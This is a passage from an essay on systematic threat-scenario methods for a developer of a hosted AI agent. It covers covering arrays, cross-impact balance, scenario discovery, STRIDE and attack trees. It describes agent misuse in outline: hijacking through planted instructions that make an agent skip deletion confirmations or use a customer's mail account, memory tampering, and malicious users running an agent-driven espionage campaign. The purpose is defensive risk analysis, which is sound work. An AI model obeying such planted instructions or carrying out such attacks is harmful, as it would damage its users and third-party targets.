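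The developer's grid has a contradiction among four levels that even checking them three at a time would miss. Suppose a careless employee uses an agent that can change only the employee's own files and accounts, the company's systems are hardened and actively monitored, and nobody except the employee can ever stop the agent. The agent has no tool that reaches further, so any damage has to happen on the company's systems. The staff who monitor those systems would see it and could cut off the agent's access, which contradicts the assumption that only the employee can stop the agent. Changing any one of the four levels can remove the contradiction. With a malicious user, for example, the agent could use the user's own machine to prepare an attack that the user then carries out against somebody else's monitored network.

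Kempf warns that judging triples can take more work than judging the configurations themselves. That is the case here, because the grid has 195 possible triples and only 171 configurations. The developer would do better to read all 171 configurations and strike out the few that make no sense, as the futures researcher Russell Rhyne did with the configurations that passed his pairwise checks. At two minutes each, this would take less than six hours.

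### Striking out what is merely unlikely

Empirical judgements are the most dangerous of the three kinds, because Ritchey's definition covers the highly improbable as well as the impossible. In April 2026, a team might have concluded that an agent acting on outside systems could not get past ordinary defences, and ruled out that pair. This would have removed 16 configurations. The 2025 espionage campaign, which fits one of them, had already shown that judgement to be wrong, and AISI's results on Zero Energy would have done so again by December.

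The pair of malicious user and approval before each action is plausible enough to keep, although an attacker would presumably prefer an agent that nobody supervises. An attacker inside a company may have no choice of agent, and may know that the colleague who approves the agent's actions approves everything. Striking out this pair would remove another nine configurations.

Zwicky and Rhyne recorded only whether a pair was possible. Ritchey uses three marks: a hyphen for a good fit, an X for an impossible pair and a K for a pair that is possible but unlikely. Kempf notes that software can then hide or show the configurations that contain a K without deleting them. The developer should reserve the X for contradictions and mark every doubtful pair with a K, recording the reason, the date and the model it had in mind. Ritchey advises writing the reasons down during the assessment, since people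 soon forget or confuse them.

Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, show how much a strict threshold can remove. They built scenarios for Earth in 1,000 years as examples of what astronomers might look for on other planets. They made one grid for society and another for technology, and scored each pair of levels from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). For society they kept the pairs that scored 2 or 3, which left 3 of 16 combinations. For technology they kept only the pairs that scored 3, which left 11 of 360. After checking which societies went with which technologies and merging similar results, they had 10 scenarios left from the original 5,760.

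The process eliminated two levels entirely, "rule by none" (a world without organised global politics) and "steampunk" (a world whose technology has no very small connected parts). Haqq-Misra and colleagues point this out, and they may be right that neither world is plausible. But anyone who wanted to think about a breakdown of global politics would find no scenario for it. The developer can guard against this by counting how many configurations each level still has after every strike-out. In the grid of 171, the text-only level has 27 and each of the other levels of tool access has 48, so none is close to disappearing.

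In the same study, the researchers used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to help judge the 20 pairs in the first grid and the 113 in the second. Claude described what each pair would mean and wrote short arguments for and against its consistency. The researchers reviewed and corrected all of this by hand and made the final judgements themselves. They found that Claude saved a lot of time but got some assessments wrong. They did not have a second group judge the pairs without Claude, so the study doesn't show whether using it made the final judgements better or worse.

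The developer could use a model in the same way, and today's models would probably make fewer mistakes. With only 84 pairs, the model's arguments would matter more than the time it saves, particularly an argument for a pair that everyone on the team was about to dismiss.

### Sixteen configurations with every possible pair

The developer can read 171 configurations in a day, but it cannot write an attack path and test the safeguards for each one. Climate researchers sometimes choose a few scenarios that differ from each other as much as possible. Software testers instead use a pairwise covering set, in which every possible pair of levels occurs at least once.

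*Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a program that must run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. These make 72 possible platforms, but ten tests are enough to cover every pair of components of different types, because each test checks many pairs at once. Each of the developer's configurations likewise contains six pairs, one for each combination of two drivers.

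The following sixteen configurations contain all 82 possible pairs. "Own systems" is short for changing the user's own systems, and "outside systems" for acting on outside systems.

| No. | Oversight latency | User intent | Tool access | Target hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before each action | Benign | Outside systems | Weak |
| 2 | Before each action | Careless | Reading outside content | Ordinary |
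| 3 | Before each action | Hijacked | Outside systems | Ordinary |
| 4 | Before each action | Malicious | Own systems | Hardened |
| 5 | Within minutes | Benign | Reading outside content | Ordinary |
| 6 | Within minutes | Careless | Outside systems | Hardened |
| 7 | Within minutes | Hijacked | Own systems | Weak |
| 8 | Within minutes | Malicious | Text only | Ordinary |
| 9 | Hours or days | Benign | Text only | Hardened |
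| 10 | Hours or days | Careless | Own systems | Ordinary |
| 11 | Hours or days | Hijacked | Outside systems | Ordinary |
| 12 | Hours or days | Malicious | Reading outside content | Weak |
| 13 | Never | Benign | Own systems | Ordinary |
| 14 | Never | Careless | Text only | Weak |
| 15 | Never | Hijacked | Reading outside content | Hardened |
| 16 | Never | Malicious | Outside systems | Ordinary |

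Sixteen is the smallest number of configurations that can cover every allowed pair, because latency and intent alone form 16 possible pairs and each configuration contains only one of them. Forbidden pairs can make the minimum harder to work out, and *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) studies their effect for factors with two levels. The two forbidden pairs in this grid do not change the minimum.

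The set is also easy to construct by hand. The developer draws a square with the four latencies as rows and the four intents as columns, then fills it with levels of tool access so that each level appears once in every row and column. The developer can arrange the square so that the only impossible entry is text-only access for a hijacked agent with approval before each action. Replacing text-only access with outside systems in that entry gives configuration 3. The developer then adds a level of hardening to each entry so that every hardening level appears with every level of the other drivers. Because each row has four entries and there are only three hardening levels, one level must repeat. Here it is ordinary defences, which appear in half of the sixteen configurations.

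Suppose the agent normally asks for confirmation before it deletes a file, but a planted instruction can make it skip this step. The safeguard then fails whenever a hijacked agent can change the user's own systems, whatever the latency and the hardening. Configuration 7 combines those two levels, so the team has a chance to notice the failure when it works through that configuration. A covering set gives the team such a chance for every safeguard that fails under a particular pair of levels.

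The four benign configurations, a quarter of the set, describe no threat and are there only for comparison.

### How many conditions a failure needs

Whether pairs are enough depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, gathered evidence on this from several kinds of software. In an earlier study of 342 medical device recalls, 109 had enough detail to analyse, and tests of all pairs of settings could have found 97% of the flaws in those 109. Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. According to the NIST guide, a single condition triggered 67% of the failures there, while tests of all pairs would have found 93% and tests of all triples 98%.

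One or two conditions explained a smaller share of the failures in other software. They were enough for a little over 70% of the failures in an early browser and an early web server. In the planning software of a NASA spacecraft, pairs revealed more than 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interface. None of the failures that Kuhn and colleagues reviewed needed more than six conditions, and NIST's *Our Research Program* reports the same limit, with few if any exceptions, for thousands of failure reports. NIST's guide warns that testing pairs alone may miss 10 to 40% of bugs or more and is not sufficient for critical software. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a NIST summary of six such studies, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

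This evidence is weaker still when applied to the misuse of agents, because attackers search for combinations of settings that work, including rare ones that ordinary users would come across only by accident. Kuhn and colleagues also thought that the approach might work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and an attack is a sequence of events. The developer therefore shouldn't expect sixteen configurations to reveal 93 or 97% of its threats. The studies give it some reason to start with pairs and a strong reason to go on to larger combinations.

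### What the sixteen leave out, and what to add

The sixteen scenarios contain 63 of the 195 possible triples, or about a third. Covering all 195 would take at least 57 configurations, a third of the whole grid, because latency, intent and tool access have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 triples. The two forbidden pairs exclude seven of these, and each configuration can contain only one of the remaining 57.

One missing triple is a malicious user with an agent that acts on outside systems and that others can stop only after hours or days. Its three pairs appear in configurations 11, 12 and 16, but no configuration has all three levels. This combination fits the 2025 espionage campaign best, so the set leaves out the case the developer started with. Configuration 16 comes close, with "never" in place of "hours or days", but it would lead the team to different safeguards. If nobody can stop the agent, the developer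 first has to give somebody a way to do so, whereas faster alerts may be enough if somebody can already stop it after a day.

A different set of sixteen could include this triple but would have to leave out others, because any sixteen configurations miss at least 41 of the 57 triples of latency, intent and tool access.

Some pairs also appear only in configurations where harm is least likely. The table pairs a malicious user with changes to their own systems only in configuration 4, where somebody approves every action and the target is hardened. A team working through the table might well conclude that the attack fails, and never ask what would happen if the review came later or the target were weaker.

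The developer should therefore add configurations by judgement, in three situations:

- A documented incident fits a possible configuration that is not in the set. The espionage campaign meets this condition, so the developer should add "hours or days, malicious, outside systems, ordinary" straight away.
- The team can explain why three levels together would do something that no two of them would. In the campaign, the tools let the agent reach its targets, the users wanted the harm, and the delay gave them time to cause it.
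- A dangerous pair appears only alongside strong protection. The team can then copy the configuration and weaken one protection at a time, for example by changing configuration 4 from approval before each action to review after hours or days.

If the developer can add more than a handful of configurations, it can cover the triples that matter most to it. For example, it might combine every latency with each of the two intents that involve an adversary (hijacked and malicious) and each of the two levels of tool access that let an agent change something (own systems and outside systems). This makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 triples. Configurations 3, 4, 7, 11 and 16 already contain five of them, so the developer would need 11 more configurations to cover the rest. That would bring the total to 27, less than half of the 57 or more needed to cover every triple.

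Adding scenarios by judgement brings back some of the weaknesses of the workshop, because people tend to add the threats they already know. The team should list these additions separately from the sixteen and record a reason for each. When it later compares its scenarios with real incidents, it can see which matches came from the covering set and which from its own judgement.

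## Testing combinations for consistency: methods from climate research

After the developer struck out impossible pairs, 171 configurations remained. In many of them, the levels fit together badly without contradicting each other. Climate researchers use one method that grades combinations by how well their parts support each other, and another that searches a computer model for the conditions under which a plan fails. They use both to study slow changes in whole societies, so it is unclear whether either would work for scenarios about attackers.

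### Starting from the outcome

Future warming depends on emissions, which depend on population, income, technology and politics. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, developed emissions scenarios in 1990 and 1992. A 1995 evaluation recommended significant changes because researchers had come to better understand driving forces such as the carbon intensity of the energy supply and the income gap between developed and developing countries. For the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000), six modelling teams turned four written storylines into 40 scenarios. The report described all 40 as equally valid and assigned them no probabilities.

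Experts traditionally write such storylines in group discussions, and modellers then quantify them. A model can only check the factors it includes, and many models leave out politics. *Using cross impact balance analysis to quantify the internal consistency* warns that energy models often combine technological, political and social assumptions without checking whether they fit together. A scenario's numbers can therefore be consistent even when its assumptions contradict each other.

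In the early 2010s, climate researchers began work on a new set of scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. They started from two outcomes: how hard a society would find it to cut its emissions (challenges to mitigation) and how hard it would find it to cope with a changing climate (challenges to adaptation). Both can be low, medium or high together, or either can be much greater than the other, which gives five types of pathway. The researchers then asked which social and economic developments would lead to each type. The pathways leave out climate policy so that modellers can combine the same society with different policies and different amounts of warming.

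The developer could work backwards in the same way from how hard the harm is to prevent and how hard it is to repair. An agent that deletes a customer's files may be hard to stop, but a backup makes the damage easy to undo. Blocking outgoing mail might prevent an agent from leaking a file, but nobody can recall the file once it has leaked. Oversight latency affects how much damage there is to repair, but none of the grid's four drivers covers whether anyone can repair it.

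### The cross-impact balance algorithm

Cross-impact balance scores whether the levels in a configuration support or undermine one another. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, sets out the procedure:

1. Experts score the direct influence of each level of one driver on each level of every other driver. The scale usually runs from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).
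2. The analyst picks a configuration and adds up the scores that its levels give to every level of every driver, including the levels that the configuration does not contain.
3. The configuration is consistent if no driver would score higher at another level. Ties are allowed.

In symbols, let zᵢ be the level of driver i in the configuration, and let Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) be the influence of that level on level l of driver j. The total for level l is

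θⱼ(l) = the sum of Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) over all drivers i other than j

and the configuration is consistent if θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l) for every driver j and every level l. If it is not, its inconsistency is the largest gap between the total of a chosen level and that of a better-scoring alternative. Analysts can therefore rank configurations as well as accept or reject them.

Weimer-Jehle gives the example of five people who each agree, disagree or have no opinion on a question, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Given who listens to whom, only two are consistent. Either nobody has an opinion, or Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray take the same position in both cases, although neither influences the other directly. Adding up the scores can reveal this pattern, which striking out inconsistent pairs would miss.

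### A small example with invented scores

Suppose the developer uses only three drivers with two levels each. The scores below are invented. Each number shows how strongly the level on the left favours the level at the top of the column over its alternative. The alternative gets the same number with the opposite sign.

| Level in the configuration | Outside systems (or own systems) | Hours or days (or within minutes) | Malicious (or benign) |
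|---|---|---|---|
| Own systems | – | +1 | −2 |
| Outside systems | – | −2 | +1 |
| Within minutes | +1 | – | −2 |
| Hours or days | −2 | – | +1 |
| Benign | 0 | 0 | – |
| Malicious | +1 | +1 | – |

Each score has a plausible reason behind it. For example, outside systems get −2 for slow oversight because the developer expects people to watch a powerful agent closely. Slow oversight gets −2 for outside systems because a sensible employer would not give such tools to an agent that nobody checks until the next day. Malicious users get +1 for both because they would like powerful tools and little supervision.

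The 2025 espionage campaign combines the levels "outside systems", "hours or days" and "malicious user". The total for "outside systems" is −2 + 1 = −1, so "own systems" would score +1 and fit better. The total for "hours or days" is also −2 + 1 = −1, so "within minutes" would fit better too. Only malicious intent, with a total of 1 + 1 = 2, is at its best level. The combination is inconsistent by 2, the gap between −1 and +1.

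| Tool access | Oversight latency | User intent | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own systems | Within minutes | Benign | 2 |
| Own systems | Within minutes | Malicious | 8 |
| Own systems | Hours or days | Benign | 0 |
| Own systems | Hours or days | Malicious | 2 |
| Outside systems | Within minutes | Benign | 0 |
| Outside systems | Within minutes | Malicious | 2 |
| Outside systems | Hours or days | Benign | 4 |
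| Outside systems | Hours or days | Malicious | 2 |

Two of the eight configurations are consistent, and both have a benign user. A team that kept only these would have no misuse scenarios, even though none of its scores looks unreasonable. If it had set the two scores for a malicious user at +2 instead of +1, both of the campaign's negative totals would have risen to 0. The levels with those totals would then have tied with their alternatives, so the campaign would have counted as consistent.

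### What the IPCC's earlier scenarios under-represented

In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) applied cross-impact balance to the IPCC's 2000 scenarios, which climate researchers had already used for years. They found that the four storylines varied widely in internal consistency and that the set under-represented futures with very carbon-intensive development.

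Schweizer, in *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, describes an earlier version of this test in more detail. Some of the IPCC's scenarios described self-reinforcing trends, while others described unstable or transitional states, so Schweizer doubted that they were equally plausible as long-term trends. Very carbon-intensive futures, with emissions that might exceed anything in the IPCC's set, were perfectly consistent and stayed so when Schweizer changed the scores. The scenarios with the lowest emissions became much more consistent when Schweizer assumed that global environmental policy had a stronger influence. Their consistency therefore depended on a judgement about politics that the storylines had left implicit.

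Schweizer suspected overconfidence, a tendency to neglect extreme possibilities. Past long-term forecasts of American energy demand had been nearly 75% too high on average, which at least shows that experts can be far off. A standard remedy for overconfidence is to break a large question into many small ones.

Schweizer also noted that global emissions had been tracking the highest rates the IPCC considered, which seemed to support the result. But researchers had published those observations between 2006 and 2008, before Schweizer finished the study, so knowing about them could have influenced how the matrix was scored. The test is better evidence that the IPCC left out a combination its own assumptions allowed than that the method can make predictions. Finding such an omission would be enough to make the method useful to a developer.

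### Ranking 1.5 million combinations

Climate researchers later applied cross-impact balance to the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways while the pathways were still in development. They asked 74 experts to choose the factors that would do most to determine the challenges to mitigation and adaptation, and 25 replied in time. The most common choices were income per person (84% of respondents), extreme poverty (76%) and population (68%). The researchers kept every factor that at least a quarter of respondents had chosen. They also kept education, which only 24% had chosen, because workshop participants had discussed it at length. This left 13 factors.

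The 13 factors, with three levels each (a low, medium or high trend), make 3¹³ = 1,594,323 combinations. The matrix needed 13 × 12 × 9 = 1,404 scores, more than any one expert could judge well, so the researchers divided the work among 19 experts according to their fields. They asked each expert whether a given trend, with nothing else known, would make another trend more or less likely, and how strongly. Those who did this at a workshop gave 108 scores in an hour or less.

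Software then ranked all the combinations by inconsistency. The worst scored 93 or more, while the best 1,000 scored from 0 to 9. The researchers studied those 1,000, including the ones that weren't perfectly consistent, and sorted them by how hard mitigation and adaptation would be. All five types of pathway appeared. In 850 of the combinations, the challenges of mitigation and adaptation were both low, both medium or both high, so the two types in which one challenge is greater than the other were possible but less common.

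Many determinants had scores from more than one expert, so the researchers could split the scores into two panels and run the analysis twice. In both panels, poor governance went with high challenges to adaptation. In one panel, a strong capacity for innovation made it easier to cut emissions but not necessarily to adapt. The researchers had not expected this, and the other panel gave a different result. The finding about governance is therefore better supported, though by only two panels.

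The sorting also depended on choices unrelated to consistency. The researchers decided which determinants counted towards each challenge and how much weight each had, and found that other choices could strongly affect which type a combination belonged to. For the type with hard mitigation and easy adaptation, they saw no particular logic behind the high population and good governance, which simply reflected that the combinations did not fit the other types. When a computer sorts 1,000 combinations into groups, analysts can be tempted to explain every group, including those with no particular logic behind them.

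The developer's 84 pairs of levels would need 168 scores, one for each direction of influence in each pair. At the workshop's pace, scoring them would take less than two hours. Discussing the reasons for the scores would take much longer but would probably be more useful.

### Searching a model for the conditions of failure

Scenario discovery, which uses no consistency scores, defines scenarios as sets of future states in which a proposed policy misses its goals (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015, *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*). The analyst runs a computer model of the policy many times with different values for the drivers and marks the runs with bad outcomes. An algorithm then looks for a few ranges of driver values that contain most of the bad runs and few of the other runs. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification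 and Data-Mining Algorithms*, says the purpose is to help decision-makers find hedges against those conditions.

The ranges together form a box, and Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, lists the measures of a good one. In this method, coverage is the share of all bad runs that fall inside the box, and density is the share of runs inside the box that are bad:

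coverage = bad runs in the box ÷ all bad runs

density = bad runs in the box ÷ all runs in the box

A box should also restrict few drivers, so that people can understand it. These aims conflict, as a published example shows. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* reanalyzes the data that Ben Bryant and Rob Lempert used to introduce the method in 2010. The data come from 882 runs of a renewable energy policy model with nine drivers, and 89 of the runs (10%) ended badly. The algorithm starts with a box around all the runs and repeatedly removes thin slices to raise the share of bad runs inside.

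When the algorithm had peeled as far as it could, the box restricted six drivers and contained 45 runs, all of them bad, for a density of 100% but a coverage of only 51%. A looser box restricted three drivers: the biomass supply was limited, the fallback price of biomass was high, and demand responded little to price. It contained 95 runs, of which 68 were bad, for a coverage of 76% and a density of 72%. All three drivers also appeared in each of ten repeats on resampled data. A fourth candidate, the cost of cellulosic fuel, was not statistically significant and could be dropped.

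The other 21 bad runs were scattered among the remaining 787, and the algorithm could not find a second box that met its threshold. About a quarter of the failures therefore had no short description, and anyone who planned only for the three-driver scenario would have been unprepared for them.

### Choosing a few that differ

Decision-makers can rarely use more than a handful of scenarios. One way to choose them is to take the conditions under which the plan fails, as scenario discovery does, but this may produce several versions of the same failure. Another is to take scenarios that differ from each other as much as possible, but these may pose no difficulty for the plan. Some climate researchers therefore select for both vulnerability and diversity, so that the chosen scenarios are relevant to the decision and unlike each other.

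The developer can measure how different two configurations are by counting the drivers on which their levels differ. The espionage campaign differs from configuration 16 only in oversight latency. It differs on all four drivers from configuration 7, in which a hijacked agent changes the user's files on a weak system and someone notices within minutes. If there is room for only two scenarios, the developer would get the most diversity by choosing the campaign and configuration 7.

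But counting levels gives every change equal weight. Moving from "hours or days" to "never" changes only one level, yet it calls for a different safeguard. A better measure would be the number of safeguards that two scenarios would test differently, but the developer can count these only after working out the attack paths. Until then, the developer can reasonably use diversity to shorten a list of dangerous configurations that it has already made by a better method.

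### Whether the methods carry over to misuse

Cross-impact balance has been used to develop threat scenarios at least once before. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, from ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart research centre where the method originated, describes a project from 2010 to 2014 on the supply chain for medicines. The centre used the method to develop threat scenarios, and the project designed security measures based on them. The threats included counterfeits and the smuggling of dangerous drugs, as well as accidents in packaging or cold storage. The project shows that the method can be applied to crime, but it doesn't show that the scenarios matched any later crimes.

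The main difficulty is that a consistent pathway describes conditions that keep each other in place. That suits a trend that has to last for decades, but an attack has to last only until the attacker has the money or the files. Schweizer's "unstable" scenarios were a flaw in a set of long-term trends, whereas an attacker would look for instability, such as a brief period in which a powerful agent goes unwatched. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, acknowledge that current versions of cross-impact balance identify equilibria and do not model abrupt breaks, and that fixing this would require fundamental changes to the method.

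In the invented example, the experts could have solved the problem by giving attackers higher scores, but this may not always work. Each score describes one driver's influence on another with nothing else known, and that influence may depend on a third driver. For example, slow oversight may discourage ordinary customers from giving an agent powerful tools, but not attackers, who use their own accounts and want no supervision. A single score has to average over both groups, and it mostly reflects honest customers because nearly all customers are honest. The developer can avoid this by fixing the intent at malicious and scoring the other drivers again from the attacker's point of view. This takes more work because each intent needs its own matrix.

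Scores based on judgment are a problem in climate research too. A group's agreed score may reflect only the view of the majority or of the most senior member, and later calculations can make it look more rigorous than it was. To address this uncertainty, Ross and Ross have their panel rate its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. A program then draws new scores around the originals, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the most confident and 1.5 for the least, and evolves the scenario repeatedly. They also randomly perturb the matrix and report the share of runs in which a scenario stays consistent.

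The developer could run the same kind of test on the invented scores. If every score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point, the espionage campaign becomes consistent in only about 5% of draws, so the finding that it is inconsistent looks fairly robust. But the two scores for malicious users rest on the same assumptions about how attackers behave. If they share a single error, the figure doubles to about 10%. The test will not reveal a misunderstanding of attackers shared by the whole team, because it only adds random noise around the team's scores.

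Ross and Ross's panel may also have this weakness. One language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played all five experts on Germany's energy transition. Under the protocol, the simulated experts had to argue and record dissent, but all five may still share the model's errors about the subject. Ross and Ross mention using several different models instead, which would help if the models make different errors. Readers can inspect the reasoning in the transcripts, but few would read all of the more than 250,000 words.

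Scenario discovery would avoid the need for experts to score consistency, but it requires a model of the outcome, and nobody has one that calculates how much harm follows from a given combination of tools, oversight, intent and defences. For break-ins, the closest substitute is a cyber range, where each test produces a real success or failure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range cost $168, so 882 runs would cost about $148,000, which a large developer could afford. However, the model succeeded in every run on that range, and an algorithm cannot separate good outcomes from bad when every outcome is the same. The developer would have to build versions of the range with different defences and different delays before someone stops the agent.

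Boxes may also be the wrong shape. In FAIR, an attack succeeds when the attacker's capability exceeds the target's resistance. When the two are plotted against each other, a diagonal line separates success from failure, and no box fits that boundary well. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* proposes testing the algorithms on boundaries that are not aligned with the axes, among other difficulties.

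Hijacking is a more promising place to start, because each run is short and the outcome is easy to recognise. The developer can plant harmless instructions in test pages, vary the agent's tools and the delay before review, and record whether the agent sends a dummy file to an outside address. A density of 72% in such a test would not mean that 72% of real attacks under those conditions succeed, because the developer chose how often each condition occurred and attackers would choose differently.

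Without a model of the outcome, the developer can still use cross-impact balance to record its judgements. In the invented example, the campaign looks inconsistent mainly because of the two scores of −2 between outside systems and slow oversight. Both scores are based on claims about what defenders do, namely that the developer watches powerful agents closely and that employers do not leave them unsupervised. The developer can check the first claim against its own staffing and alerts, and ask trial customers about the second. If either claim is false, its score should change, and the developer has probably found a weakness in its safeguards.

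The developer can also check the range of threats its team has considered by scoring all 171 configurations and comparing the ranking with the scenarios the team has already written. A consistent configuration that nobody thought of deserves a closer look, as the carbon-intensive futures did. The team should keep inconsistent configurations in the grid and note the scores that count against them. Two groups can score the matrix separately, like the two panels in the study of the pathways, and discuss the configurations on which they disagree most before averaging the scores.

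## Turning a combination into an attack path: methods from security

A configuration gives the conditions under which harm is possible, but the developer still has to work out the steps between the attacker's first request and the loss. Security analysts have done this for ordinary software since at least the 1990s, and some of their methods suit agents better than others.

### Six questions about each component

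In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) asked every product team at Microsoft to check its designs for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* lists the same six, and each has an equivalent for the hosted agent.

| Threat | Meaning | Example for the hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A stranger's email claims to come from the customer |
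| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone alters the notes that the agent keeps between sessions |
| Repudiation | Denying an action | A customer denies having ordered a payment, and no log settles it |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | The agent shows one customer's files to another |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | Planted text sets the agent an endless task |
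| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | A stranger's web page gets the agent to use the customer's mail account |

*Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues) describes how Microsoft's analysts apply the list. They draw the system as a diagram of processes, data stores, data flows and outside parties. They ask all six questions about each process, the questions on tampering, disclosure and denial of service about each store and flow, and the questions on spoofing and repudiation about each outside party. Suppose the developer draws the agent as one process, the customer's files and mail as one store, and the customer and the rest of the internet as two outside parties, with four flows between them. That makes 6 + 3 + (2 × 2) + (4 × 3) = 25 questions, which a team could get through in a day.

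The team can miss an attack by answering some of the questions too quickly. For example, it might rule out tampering with a web page on its way to the agent because the connection is encrypted, but the page's owner can plant an instruction without tampering. The team would have to find this attack under elevation of privilege, by noticing that text can make the agent use the customer's permissions.

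The diagram also shows no detail beyond the developer's product. In the espionage campaign, the attackers were customers with working accounts, and the victims' networks would fall under "the rest of the internet". Administrators who misuse their privileges pose a similar problem, which Kohnfelder and Garg left out of the six categories and listed among the threats that software cannot completely address. The developer can partly fix this by drawing a second diagram, which shows a typical target with the agent as an outside party. Hernan and colleagues likewise recommend a separate diagram for each side of any trust boundary.

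### Joining steps in a tree

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and breaks it into steps. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. These are alternatives, so the tree joins them with OR. One way to learn the combination is to overhear it, which requires the owner to say it and the burglar to be listening. The tree joins these two steps with AND because the burglar needs both.

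Analysts assign values to the lowest steps in the tree and work upwards. If the values are costs, an OR step takes the cost of its cheapest branch, and an AND step takes the sum of its branches. In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack without special equipment was a $20,000 bribe. Raising the pay of the person who knew the combination, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, increased the cost of the cheapest such attack only to $60,000, because threats were then cheaper than bribery.

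With probabilities, and if the steps are independent, the rules are:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR rule assumes that the attacker tries every branch. Suppose a criminal wants to use the hosted agent to steal records from a company. The probabilities here are invented, and all three steps are necessary:

- The criminal gets access to the agent, by opening an account under a false identity (0.6) or taking over a real customer's account (0.3).
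- The agent gets into the company's network, through a flaw in its software (0.2) or with a stolen password (0.1).
- The agent copies the records before anyone stops it (0.9).

The first step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72 and the second with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The whole attack therefore succeeds with probability 0.72 × 0.28 × 0.9, or about 18%.

A minimal set is a group of the tree's lowest steps that is enough for the attack but would not be if any step were removed. This tree has 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 minimal sets, each combining one of two kinds of account, one of two ways into the network, and copying the records in time. Copying the records in time is part of all four sets, so a safeguard that reliably prevented it would stop every attack in the tree. A perfect identity check would block only two of the sets and reduce the chance of success from 18% to about 8%.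 Even the 8% is optimistic, because criminals who could no longer open false accounts would put more effort into stealing real ones. Adding up the probabilities of the four sets would give 24%, more than the correct 18%, because several sets can succeed in the same attack.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a company that leaves flaws open probably looks after its passwords badly too. If the password worked only at companies where the flaw would also have worked, the probability of the second step would fall from 0.28 to 0.2, and that of the whole attack to about 13%.

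The drivers determine which branches an attack tree has and how likely each one is. Target hardening changes the chance of getting into the network, and oversight latency changes the chance of finishing in time. With a text-only agent, the criminal would have to carry out the break-in, and with a hijacked agent, the first step would be to get the agent to read a planted instruction.

Schneier advised analysts to pass the tree to other people, possibly over several months, and warned that they might still forget an attack. Finished branches can be reused, so the developer needs to work out only once how to "get into the company's network" for all its scenarios with an ordinary target.

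### Catalogues of techniques and lists of threats

To fill in the branches, the developer can search MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used, or ATLAS, its supplement for attacks on AI systems. A technique from either catalogue gives a step a standard name and some evidence that it is realistic, but neither catalogue covers steps that nobody has recorded yet.

In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) judged that ATLAS covers AI security but not harmful content or systems with several agents and tools. They were comparing it with their own framework, which they gave full marks on all seven points. Their framework contains 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It leaves out procedures (the exact instructions and tools for an attack) because they are too numerous and change too quickly. Scenarios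 can leave them out for the same reason, and also because a document full of procedures would be dangerous if it leaked.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the top ten risks for agents: goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. Schneider (2026), who gives this list in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, writes that it "names the ways an agent fails". An agent that competently breaks into a company for a malicious customer has not failed in that sense, so a developer who worked only from this list could easily overlook the espionage campaign.

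MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, sorts threats by where they arise. Its seven layers are the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. Schneider uses it at the end of an analysis to check whether the scenarios cover every layer.

A planted instruction can enter through a tool, stay in the agent's memory and cause an unauthorised payment weeks later. A list that sorts threats by a single feature has to put this attack in one category or split it across several. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and labelled each threat by the part of the system affected, the boundary crossed, the security property violated and the type of agent tested. These labels keep the parts of an attack together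 but don't record their order or which part caused which, so someone still has to write the attack path.

### Whether older methods can handle agents

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, claim that STRIDE and similar frameworks cannot deal with agents, because they treat a system's architecture as fixed and cannot represent an agent's reasoning, memory or changing goals. They applied MAESTRO to a prototype network-monitoring agent and then attacked the agent in two ways. They replayed network traffic until the agent slowed down, and they altered the log it used as its memory.

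The first attack is denial of service and the second is tampering, so STRIDE's original six categories cover both. Nobody applied STRIDE to the same agent. The experiments are evidence that MAESTRO can lead analysts to real threats, but not that STRIDE would have missed them.

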